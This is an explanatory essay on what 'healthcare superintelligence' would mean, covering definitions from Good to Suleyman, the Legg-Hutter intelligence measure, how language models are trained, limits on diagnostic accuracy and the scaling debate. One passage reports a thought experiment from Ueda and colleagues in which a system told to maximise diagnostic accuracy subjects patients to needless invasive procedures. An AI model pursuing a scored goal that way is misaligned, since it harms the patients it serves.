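# Healthcare Superintelligence: What It Would Be, and Whether Scaling Current Models Would Produce It

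## What superintelligence means, and what current models are

Healthcare superintelligence is a proposed form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed the best human performance across medicine. The older term "superintelligence" means an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. "Domain-specific superintelligence" would do so in only one field. Mustafa Suleyman (2025) applied that phrase to medicine in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, when he announced Microsoft's superintelligence team.

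Two related terms recur in this literature. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. Narrow AI means a system, such as a chess program, built for one task or a few related tasks.

Developers and researchers disagree about how to reach medical superintelligence. Some expect general-purpose language models, the technology behind assistants such as ChatGPT, to become good enough with more computation and data. Others focus on software that directs existing models through medical work, and a third group thinks neither approach will work without new ideas. Who is right depends partly on how medical superintelligence is defined, and existing definitions differ considerably in what they require.

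### Definitions from 1965 to 2025

Modern discussion of superintelligence usually starts with the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) describes a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any engineer. It could therefore design a machine better than itself, that machine could design a better one still, and human ability would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The argument depends on the definition covering every intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed people at everything except machine design might be very useful, but it would not start this sequence. Good was also optimistic only if the machine was docile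 enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, gave the idea its present name and a more concrete definition. A superintelligence had to be "much smarter" than even the most gifted people in almost all fields, and Bostrom's list of abilities named creativity in science, wisdom and social skill. The last two exclude a machine that is only good at calculation. Bostrom left open what the system would run on and whether it would be conscious. He ruled out companies and the scientific community because, although they can do many things that no individual can, they are not intellects and they perform much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

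Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a shorter formula: the intellect must greatly outdo human thinking "in virtually all domains of interest". The list of skills has gone. A chess program still fails the test, however thoroughly it beats human players, because it cannot outperform them at anything else. The book then describes three forms that a superintelligence could take:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster.
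- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance, across many general fields, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better in kind, roughly as human minds are better than those of other animals.

Bostrom's *FAQ* (1998) already contained part of this, separating weak superintelligence (a human-like mind running faster) from strong superintelligence (a better mind). The main change is the collective form, which lets an organisation qualify if it is far better than any that exists. This matters for AI systems that consist of several cooperating programs.

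The word entered politics in October 2025, when scientists, religious leaders and public figures called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). They wanted the prohibition to last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The call does not define the term, but a paragraph of context above it describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release is looser. A republished version, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), refers to outperforming all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) does not mention tasks and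 describes superintelligence as AI "vastly more capable than humans".

Hardin's release also recommends controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy and education. The campaign thus treats a powerful medical tool as the alternative to superintelligence, but Suleyman, writing two weeks later, classed medical AI as a kind of superintelligence. Much of the disagreement over whether a healthcare superintelligence is desirable starts with this difference in how people use the word.

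Medical writers have mostly adopted the general definition. *Will artificial intelligence solve the human resource crisis in healthcare?* (Meskó, Hetényi and Győrffy, 2018) describes artificial superintelligence as smarter than the best humans in every field. It attributes this definition to Bostrom's 2014 book, though the wording is closer to his from 1998. *Artificial superintelligence alignment in healthcare* (Ueda, Walston and colleagues, 2025) gives nearly the same definition, although the uses it discusses, such as diagnosis and treatment planning, are clinical.

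### Five questions that separate the definitions

All of these accounts describe a superintelligence as better than people at thinking. They differ on, or don't specify, whom it must outperform, on how many tasks, by what margin, under what conditions, and whether answering questions is enough.

Good's machine and Bostrom's 1998 superintelligence have to outperform the best individual human. Some definitions of AGI set a much lower standard. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) cites one by Hendrycks and colleagues that uses a well-educated adult as the comparison. The 2025 Statement may set a higher standard, because its phrase "all humans" could mean either each human individually or humanity pooling its knowledge and labour. The difference is large in medicine because physicians specialise, consult one another and publish what they find. A system could therefore diagnose better than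 any living physician and still fall short of the profession as a whole.

Definitions differ on how many tasks are required, from "all" through "essentially all" to "most". Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closest to treating this as a measurement problem in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). They expect that a general system would have to pass a very high percentage of a suitable set of tasks, probably short of 100% because individual people's abilities are uneven too, but they declined to name the figure. Any such percentage also depends on how the testers divide up the work, since reading an electrocardiogram could count as one task or forty.

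None of the definitions gives a number for the margin. They use "far", "much" or "greatly", except the press release's, under which any lead would qualify. A number would be hard to choose because many tasks have a maximum score, so the same result can look like a small or a large lead depending on the measure. If the best physician gets 95 of 100 cases right, no system can get more than five more right. But a system that is wrong once in 200 cases makes a tenth as many mistakes as that physician.

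Test conditions get the least attention in these definitions, which do not state whether the human and the machine must have the same information and time. Good noted that a chess program could beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap. He thought this would be a hollow victory and suggested shuffling the pieces' starting positions to make memorised openings useless. He also estimated that a person can learn at most ten million statements in a lifetime, which a machine could store without much difficulty. Removing that store would take away one of the machine's real advantages, but keeping it while forbidding the human to look anything up would test memory more than judgment. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in the comparison should have tools, including AI tools. To learn whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, they would rather compare it with a person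 using modern driver assistance than with a person who has none.

The remaining question is whether the system must produce new knowledge. Good's argument needs a machine that invents, and Bostrom's 1998 list includes scientific creativity. The Statement does not mention discovery, although research is presumably among "essentially all cognitive tasks". The distinction matters in medicine because a system could recognise every known disease without error and still not find a treatment for a disease that has none.

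| Definition | Whom must the system beat? | On how many tasks? | By what margin? | Same information and time? | Must it create new knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | The cleverest individual | All intellectual activities | "Far" | Not specified | Yes, at least in machine design |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best individual brains | Practically every field | "Much smarter" | Not specified | Yes, through scientific creativity |
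| Bostrom, 2014 | Humans; for the collective form, any existing cognitive system | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly" | Not specified; in the speed form, time is the advantage | Not named |
| Morris and colleagues, 2023 (superhuman and general) | Every human | Most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | Any | Left open, including use of tools | Not required, though they expect skills that no human has |
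| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | All humans, singly or together | Essentially all cognitive tasks | "Significantly" | Not specified | Not named |
| Suleyman, 2025 | Human performance in general | All tasks | "Far beyond" | Not specified | Implied by open-ended learning |

### Performance and generality as separate axes

All but one of the definitions in the table use a single term for both how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do. Morris and colleagues rate the two separately. Performance runs from Level 0, no AI, to Level 5. An "Emerging" system (Level 1) is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent" (Level 2) means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system (Level 5) outperforms everyone. The percentiles include only people who have the relevant skill, so a system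 that writes English is compared with fluent writers. They also class each system as narrow or general. A narrow system does a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

A general system is rated by the level it reaches on most tasks, not by its best results. A program that plays chess better than anyone alive but performs like a beginner at everything else is superhuman narrow AI at chess, but at best Level 1 as a general system. Morris and colleagues use the name artificial superintelligence only for general systems at Level 5, and they list no examples.

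The narrow column is well filled, and its superhuman entries include the chess engine Stockfish, the game-playing program AlphaZero and AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Morris and colleagues put AlphaFold there because it does this one task better than the world's top scientists. They say their placements are approximate. They rank Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, one level lower, as exceptional, while *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, counts it as superhuman.

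The scheme has gaps that matter for medicine. Morris and colleagues offered no test for assigning the levels, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up, still found that existing efforts lack robust comparisons with human performance. Percentiles mean little without such comparisons. The levels also describe what a system can do, which may be more than its users get from it. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 "Expert" in principle and perhaps only "Competent" in practice, because most people could not write prompts that produced its best work. A doctor or patient who describes a case badly to a medical program would likewise get less than its best work.

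A more basic problem is that the generality axis has only two values, narrow and general, and medicine falls between them, since it is much wider than protein folding but much narrower than everything. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, replaced the two values with five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied they are. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, they objected that Morris and colleagues treat generality as binary. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) more simply adds a "broad" column between narrow and general. That column includes two medical systems, MedPrompt, which is a method of prompting a general model to answer medical questions, and Med-Gemini, which is Google's medical adaptation of its Gemini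 models. A domain-specific superintelligence for medicine would belong in the same column, at the top level.

### A measure of intelligence as a sum over environments

A mathematical definition shows more exactly what it means to restrict intelligence to a domain. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would apply to people, animals and machines alike. They rejected the model of the intelligence quotient because IQ only ranks a person within a group, and the group of machines would keep changing as technology advanced. Their alternative is an absolute score:

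Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

π is the agent whose intelligence is being measured. An environment μ is anything the agent can interact with, such as a game, a maze or a market. At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate, with a limit on the total reward each can give. Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the resulting score.

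K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) therefore halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity. The weights have to be unequal because, as *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains, a plain average is impossible over infinitely many environments with no limit on their complexity. Simple environments get the most weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), this weighting is meant to encourage agents to apply that principle themselves.

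The set E is where a domain comes in. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that the formula still works as a measure when E is a smaller set. Domain-specific intelligence is then the same sum over a subset M, for example over the environments that make up medical practice:

Υ_M(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed only over environments μ in M

An invented example shows that the two sums can rank the same two agents differently. Three environments have complexities of 2, 3 and 3 bits, so their weights are 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, and the total reward in each is at most 1. A generalist earns 0.6 in each environment and scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. A specialist earns 1.0 in the second environment and 0.1 in the other two, and scores 0.125 + 0.025 + 0.0125 = 0.1625. The generalist scores higher over all three environments, but the specialist scores higher over the second alone, 0.125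 to 0.075.

The formula is a theoretical definition with limited practical use, because no program can compute K for every environment. This follows from the halting problem (no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever finish). The weighting also fits medicine poorly. Each extra 100 bits of program length cuts an environment's weight by a factor of about 10^30, and a realistic patient takes a long program to describe, so superhuman medical skill would add almost nothing to the full sum. Even within M, the simplest cases would dominate, whereas a hospital would more likely weight cases by how common they are or how much harm an error does. The formula also assumes the reward is supplied, while in medicine somebody has to decide what counts as a good outcome and then wait to see whether it happens.

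### Whether the word survives being narrowed

If outperforming people in a restricted domain were enough for superintelligence, a pocket calculator would qualify, because computers have long been better than people at arithmetic. Anyone free to choose the domain could narrow it until the claim was true. Such systems are usually called narrow AI. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, since revised) puts AlphaFold in that category, along with chess programs, and reserves "super-human" for systems that can do roughly all human intellectual tasks on their own.

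*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* summarises a related argument by the AI researcher François Chollet that benchmarks measure skill, which a model can gain from enough training data without any general ability to reason. A high score in one field may then mainly reflect the amount of training data from that field. Legg and Hutter describe the same pattern in history. Memory and numerical calculation once looked like hallmarks of human intelligence, until machines made them trivial, and machines later mastered chess largely through brute-force search.

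Medicine involves many different tasks. A physician takes a history from a frightened patient, reads images, weighs probabilities, plans treatment over months and meets conditions that no textbook describes. A system that surpassed the best people at nearly all of this, including cases unlike any in its training, would differ enough from a narrow tool like a calculator to justify the term "healthcare superintelligence". The term is useful only if the domain is broad. A program that reads chest X-rays better than any radiologist is superhuman narrow AI, and calling it a superintelligence only makes it sound more impressive.

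However, a broad definition creates a problem for defenders of the term, because the more of medicine it covers, the more it requires the abilities on Bostrom's 1998 list. Talking with patients takes social skill, and advising a dying person on whether to continue treatment takes something like general wisdom. A medical superintelligence in the full sense might be hard to distinguish from a general system used in a hospital. "Domain-specific" is therefore best read as a claim about where the makers have shown high performance. Showing that the system lacks abilities outside the domain would require separate evidence.

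### How current models are made

AlphaFold reached the top of its column by training for a single task. The language models now at the centre of the medical debate were instead broad from the start and uneven in quality. They are neural networks trained to predict text. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. OpenAI reported 175 billion parameters for GPT-3 in 2020, and Meta reported 405 billion for the largest version of Llama 3.1 in 2024. Many developers no longer publish the figure.

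A training program sets the network's parameters automatically, using a vast collection of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The program adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Larger networks trained on more text improve in a regular way that researchers describe with scaling laws, and much of the case for scaling rests on these laws.

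Models acquire medical knowledge the same way. Capturing which findings go with which diseases helps a network predict the next word of a case report, so training pushes its parameters in that direction without anyone writing down a rule. But the loss measures how well the network predicts text, and text contains mistakes, so a fluent continuation can be false.

A network fresh from this stage continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and an algorithm adjusts it according to a score. In its simplest form the adjustment is

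θ ← θ + α · (r − b) · ∇ log p(answer)

Here θ is the set of parameters, r is the answer's score, and b is the average score the model has been getting. The term ∇ log p(answer) is the direction of change in θ that would make this answer more probable, and α sets the step size. The update makes an answer more likely if it scored above average and less likely if it scored below. The score r corresponds to the reward in Legg and Hutter's formula, but developers can train only in environments for which they have a score.

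Developers score answers in two main ways. One is to have people compare pairs of answers, then train a second network on their choices to predict which answers they would prefer. The other is to use a fast, objective automatic check, such as running a piece of code or comparing a sum with the known result. Preference scores are available for almost any subject, but they reward what people like, which is sometimes a confident wrong answer. Automatic checks are harder to fool but exist for far fewer subjects.

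Automatic checks made it possible to train reasoning models, which became prominent with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. These models write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. Reinforcement learning makes them more likely to produce series that end in correct results, and these often include trying an approach, finding an error and starting again. The extra steps use more computation on every question, so a model's score now depends on how long its operators let it run. The definitions don't specify whether a model and a doctor should get equal time, so anyone comparing the two has to decide.

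A model can also write instructions for other software, which allows it to work as an agent. The model receives a goal and writes a request, for instance to search a database, run a program or open a patient's record. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its next request, and this repeats until it produces a final answer. An orchestrator is software that directs one or more models through the steps of a task in this way, sometimes giving each a different role.

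In ordinary use, none of this changes the model's parameters, which stay fixed unless the developers train it again. The model can use whatever is in its current text, including notes that an orchestrator has saved from earlier sessions. But unlike a physician, who learns from earlier patients, it has the same parameters for its ten-thousandth patient as for its first.

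## What a healthcare superintelligence would have to do

Published definitions of medical superintelligence differ on how good the system must be, and even more on what it must be good at. A model whose parameters stay fixed after training could meet some of these definitions, but others exclude it no matter how well it scores.

### Four medical definitions

The least demanding definition comes from Microsoft. In a post, Suleyman says he expects medical superintelligence within a few years and describes it as "expert level performance at the full range of diagnostics", together with strong planning and prediction in working clinics. The same post sets a higher bar for superintelligence in general, defining it as going far beyond human performance. Suleyman has also put the medical goal more strongly. *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (Topol, 2026) quotes him as expecting models "better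 than the vast majority of expert clinicians in any discipline at diagnosis", though some clinicians could still be better than such models.

Breadth makes up part of the difference, because a system that only matched the experts in every specialty would have broader expertise than any one physician, though not broader than the profession as a whole.

Reis-Filho and Chang, who work on AI for cancer research, proposed a much stricter definition in August 2026. Their "biomedical superintelligence" must generate new biomedical knowledge that survives empirical testing, and turn that knowledge into better decisions for patients than the best human experts make "when given access to the same information". Perfect diagnosis alone would not qualify, nor would discovering drugs without improving decisions about patients.

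Their condition that the system and the experts have the same information settles a point that most general definitions leave open. It keeps a system from being judged better than doctors merely because it saw a scan they did not. But the condition is hard to apply to a system that makes discoveries. If the experts also receive its discoveries, they may decide just as well as it does, but if they don't, the two sides no longer have the same information.

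Ueda and colleagues use "healthcare superintelligence" to mean general superintelligence applied to health care, including population health and possibly the discovery of new medical knowledge. Its abilities would extend beyond medicine, so it would not be a domain-specific superintelligence.

In *LLMs Alone Won't Bring Us Medical Superintelligence*, Mullie (2026), chief AI researcher at Doximity, which offers an AI assistant to American clinicians, defines the goal as a system that learns from its failures and eventually improves the way it learns. It must do so without losing established knowledge, and physicians decide what counts as an improvement. Mullie argues that a new treatment may help patients with one disease, while a better method for finding treatments may help patients with many. His definition sets no level of performance, so a steadily improving program could meet it and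 still be worse than a junior doctor. A program that outperformed every doctor would not qualify if it had stopped learning. Doximity also offers physician oversight, so it has a commercial interest in a definition that requires it.

### Answering, managing and discovering

These definitions mix three targets that call for different abilities and different evidence.

Answering means using existing medical knowledge to reach the right conclusion from a patient's information. It depends mostly on reasoning, supported by a very large memory. A typical task is to name the disease that best explains a set of symptoms and test results. An examiner can score the answer within minutes if the diagnosis is already known.

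Managing a patient means choosing what to do, seeing what happens and choosing again until the patient is better or has had the best care possible. This is problem-solving under limits of time, money, risk and what the patient wants. Success is measured by the patient's outcome, which may take years to appear. A medical student who blogs as adityajain42 proposes a medical superintelligence that would only manage patients. It would train on people's health records in chronological order until it could forecast how a life is likely to go, then pick the sequence of actions with the best forecast. It would rank forecasts roughly by quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year, plus the patient's comfort or satisfaction.

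A healthcare superintelligence would have to do more than forecast. A model can learn that patients with a certain blood marker tend to die early. As Reis-Filho and Chang point out, the marker may drive the disease, reflect some other process or identify people whom doctors treated differently. A drug against the marker would be likely to help only in the first case.

Discovery means finding out something nobody knows, such as the cause of a disease or a drug that works against it. It requires creativity, meaning ideas that are new and useful, and experiments to show which of those ideas are true. Reis-Filho and Chang distinguish discovery from acceleration, which gets researchers to the end of a known path faster.

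| Definition | Answering | Managing | Discovering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman | Expert level in all diagnostics | "Highly capable" planning and prediction | Not part of the medical definition |
| Reis-Filho and Chang | Not sufficient | Better decisions than the best experts | Required, with empirical validation |
| Ueda and colleagues | Beyond humans | Beyond humans, for individuals and populations | Expected as a possible benefit |
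| Mullie | Exact where an exact answer exists | Physicians judge whether care has improved | Through better methods of learning |

Better answers do not automatically lead to better outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide the care. Of the 103 officers in the trial, 52 used a tool in which OpenAI's GPT-4o checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Experts reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds that an officer recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high.

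But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favour (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which is compatible with a moderate benefit or with none. Failures were rarer than the researchers had expected, and two weeks is a short time to see the effect of better care. The experts also judged written records, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care.

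Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, cites this trial in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* (2026) as an example of an old problem in measuring quality of care. Hospitals spent decades improving the processes that were easiest to measure, but patients did not always do better.

### The limit set by information

The information available about a patient limits how accurately anyone can diagnose them, including a superintelligence. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical symptoms, histories and test results, but 700 have disease A and 300 have disease B. A doctor who always diagnoses A is right 70% of the time. One who diagnoses A in a random 70% of the patients and B in the rest, to match the true proportions, is right for about 490 of the A patients and 90 of the B patients, or 58% overall. Nobody who sees only these records can expect to be right more than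 70% of the time.

The general formula is

highest possible accuracy = Σ P(x) · max P(d | x), summed over every possible record x

P(x) is the share of patients who have the record x. P(d | x) is the share of those patients who have the disease d, and "max" picks the largest such share, that of the most common disease. Statisticians call one minus this sum the Bayes error. The example has only one record, so the sum is 0.7.

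If the best doctors are already right 65% of the time on these patients, a perfect reader would beat them by only five percentage points, making 300 mistakes per 1,000 patients where the doctors make 350. A definition of superintelligence that requires performance "far beyond" the best experts therefore can't apply to this task.

Doctors are not always that close to the ceiling. adityajain42 recounts a well-known question in which a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it never misses a real case but wrongly comes back positive for 5% of healthy people. What is the chance that somebody with a positive result has the disease? Among 1,000 people there will be one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the answer is about 2%. Only 18% of the physicians and medical students asked in 1978 got it right, and 23% did in a 2014 replication. A better reasoner would have an advantage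 here, although a pocket calculator with the right formula would be enough.

Doctors may also miss information that is in the record. Topol describes AI systems that estimate blood pressure, blood sugar control and the risk of kidney disease from a photograph of the retina. Others find signs of diabetes in an ordinary chest X-ray or of anaemia in an electrocardiogram. Expert clinicians cannot see these things. AI may therefore be able to tell apart patients who look identical to a doctor, and its lead on such tasks could be very large. Topol cautions that much of this work needs further validation before it reaches medical practice.

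The ceiling is hard to determine for real patients. In the example it can be found by counting, but real records are almost never identical, so researchers cannot group matching patients and count how many have each disease. The best score anyone has achieved shows only that the ceiling is at least that high. Test cases can also give a false impression of the ceiling. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, notes that the published teaching cases in one common test contain enough clues for a doctor to reason out the diagnosis. Patients who have just arrived at a clinic often provide far fewer clues, so a large lead on the teaching cases could shrink in the clinic.

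### How a test raises the limit

A doctor who cannot tell A from B can order a test. Suppose it comes back positive for 90% of patients with B and negative for 90% of patients with A:

| Test result | Patients with A | Patients with B | Best answer | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 70 | 270 | B | 270 |
| Negative | 630 | 30 | A | 630 |

The reader is now right 900 times out of 1,000, and the highest possible accuracy has risen from 70% to 90%. Any competent reader of the result gets the full benefit, because the improvement comes from the new information.

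A test improves accuracy only if at least one of its results would change the answer. For example, one that comes back positive for 50% of patients with B and 30% of patients with A would give 150 positives with B and 210 with A, so "A" would still be the better answer after a positive result. It would also be the better answer after a negative one, and accuracy would stay at 70%. Much of the skill in diagnosis is therefore deciding what to ask or measure next. A system that chose better than doctors do could be much more accurate than they are, even if it interpreted the results no better.

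Some useful measurements can be taken only after treatment starts. Reis-Filho and Chang describe a study of small-cell lung cancer in which researchers measured the tumour DNA circulating in patients' blood. The level before treatment did not show who would respond to platinum chemotherapy, but after one cycle it had fallen by more than half in every patient who responded. A more intelligent interpretation of the first measurement could not have made up for the lack of the second.

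In other cases the information doesn't exist anywhere. Reis-Filho and Chang gave two teams of AI agents 20 high-stakes decisions from the history of drug development, with only the evidence available at the time. The agents made better decisions than the companies had in some cases, but repeated the original mistake in others because the evidence that would have revealed it didn't exist yet. The same models reached different conclusions as more evidence became available. This is better as an illustration than as a measurement, since they don't give the number of cases in each group, and the models might have learned during training how some of the drugs turned out.

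Discovery can raise the ceiling on diagnosis by creating new kinds of measurement. Topol's example is the p-tau217 blood test, which can detect the risk of Alzheimer's disease many years before symptoms. Doctors can order a test like this once it exists, so a machine that invented such tests would help patients a great deal but might not widen its lead over doctors at diagnosis.

### Why the most accurate diagnosis may not be the best care

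The same 1,000 patients show how a system could be better at answering questions but worse at managing patients. Suppose each patient can have only one treatment, and that treating a B patient for A does 10 units of harm while treating an A patient for B does 1. Treating everyone for A harms the 300 B patients, for a total of 300 × 10 = 3,000 units. Treating everyone for B harms the 700 A patients, for a total of 700 × 1 = 700. The second policy is much better for the patients, even though it matches the correct diagnosis for only 30% of them.

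The 90% test reduces the total harm further, to 370, because treating according to its results leaves 30 B patients and 70 A patients with the wrong treatment. But suppose the test is invasive and does half a unit of harm to each patient. This adds 500 and brings the total to 870, so the patients would be better off if the doctors treated everyone for B without testing.

Ueda and colleagues give an extreme example, a thought experiment in which developers tell a system to achieve 100% diagnostic accuracy. It might put every patient through unnecessary scans, invasive procedures and screening for rare diseases. They describe the scenario as deliberately simplified, but milder forms of the problem arise wherever a medical system is scored on accuracy but not on the harm and expense of achieving it. How much harm to accept for more certainty also depends on the patient. Two people with the same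 odds may reasonably choose differently, so managing their care has no single right answer that a more intelligent system could find without asking them.

### Whether intelligence is what health care lacks

Some writers accept that machines may outperform doctors but doubt that this would improve health very much. Adityajain42 argues that if superhuman doctors were enough, the exceptional, dedicated physicians at Harvard's hospitals would already have fixed American health care. Costs keep rising, and insurers, hospitals, drug companies and patients have conflicting incentives. The blog gives the example of a Massachusetts insurer that stopped covering a class of drugs for diabetes and obesity despite strong evidence that they work. Better diagnosis would not get those drugs to the patients who lost coverage.

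The Kenyan trial shows similar losses after a clinician has recognised the problem. Officers judged about half of the adults they assessed to be at risk of diabetes, but only 5% to 6% of those at risk were tested for it. Among patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, 17% started treatment in the group with the tool and 24% in the group without it. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, yet officers followed the advice completely in only about 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%.

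Magnavita (2026), in *Superintelligence*, argues that the real challenge is a health system that everyone who needs it can use. His example is obstructive sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. He reports that it affects 54% of Italian adults, that doctors have diagnosed 4% of cases and that less than 2% of cases are treated. Out of 1,000 adults, about 540 have the condition, 22 have a diagnosis and fewer than 11 are under treatment. These figures partly weaken his argument, because most cases are undiagnosed. Cheap expert attention could help find more of them, provided patients could also get the sleep test and the treatment.

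The main reply to the objection is that where doctors are scarce, cheap expertise is itself a form of access. Suleyman describes the goal partly in these terms, as world-class clinical knowledge "available everywhere". According to Agweyu and colleagues, sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich OECD countries. The model in their trial cost about four US cents per patient, excluding the cost of the rest of the system. They also cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system, so reaching care is often not the main problem. The estimate does not separate deaths due to wrong decisions from those due to missing drugs and equipment.

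Some direct evidence supports the reply. Michigan Public (2026) reported on Njeri, a clinician who used the tool in the Kenyan clinics. She credits it with a child's referral that she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. One case cannot show how often this happens. Topol cites a larger study of nearly 40,000 visits in Nairobi, in which clinicians with an AI tool made fewer errors of diagnosis and treatment. He calls it a randomised trial, while Agweyu and colleagues describe a study of the same size in the same network as a quality-improvement study. The study Topol cites measured errors, and the later trial did not find a clear effect on patients' recovery.

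The reply is a better argument for cheap, competent systems than for superintelligence. A clinic without a doctor would get most of the benefit from a system as good as an ordinary doctor, and GPT-4o was far from the strongest model available by the time the trial appeared. Abilities beyond those of the best specialists would matter more for patients whom no specialist can currently diagnose or cure. Better advice will change little where drugs, money or staff to follow up with patients are in short supply. A new treatment that needs less of all three, such as one injection instead of a lifetime of daily pills, might change a lot, but someone would first have to discover it.

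## The case for scaling up general models

Supporters of scaling expect general models to reach superhuman medical skill through more computation and data, without a special design for medicine. Their main evidence comes from other fields, where general methods have repeatedly overtaken methods that experts built for one subject. If medicine follows this pattern, larger and better-trained general models will gain clinical skill along with many other abilities, and developers should spend their money on building them.

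### The bitter lesson

The usual starting point is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton (2019), a leading reinforcement learning researcher. Sutton claimed that over 70 years of AI research, the most effective methods had been general ones that make use of computation, because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Researchers tend to plan as if the amount available were fixed. If it were, the best way to improve a program would be to build human expertise into it. But within a few years they have far more computation, and programs that can use it outperform those that rely on expertise.

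Sutton gives four examples. The chess program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search (using computation to try many possibilities), to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Each time, Sutton says, built-in knowledge helped at first, but progress then levelled off until search or learning produced a breakthrough.

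Curated guidelines, reasoning steps copied from doctors and extra training on medical questions all build human knowledge into a system. The lesson therefore predicts that a specialised clinical tool will lead until a larger general model passes it.

This is a generalisation from history, and medicine differs from some of the cases behind it. A chess or Go program can play millions of games against itself and learn at once who won each of them, while a treatment may take years to show its effect. The essay is also an awkward source for people who want to scale language models, because Sutton wanted agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a network trained on human writing contains much of what people have discovered. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton in 2025, describes him as a sceptic about language models. In Patel's paraphrase,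 which he admits may not match Sutton's own view, a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and purpose-built practice tasks to learn to use a spreadsheet.

### The argument in 2026

Patel put this objection to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei said he still believed what he wrote in a 2017 document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In his account, clever techniques matter little compared with the amount of computation, the quantity, quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and enough numerical stability for training to run smoothly. Predicting text was one such objective, and he thinks reinforcement learning is another.

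Amodei answers the objection about practice tasks by comparing reinforcement learning with the early GPT models. GPT-1, which was trained on a narrow collection of literary text, did not generalise well, but GPT-2, which was trained on a broad sample of the internet, could do things nobody had trained it to do. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to develop in the same way, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks, until models can handle tasks outside their training. If he is right, a model could become very good at managing patients without practising in a realistic simulated hospital.

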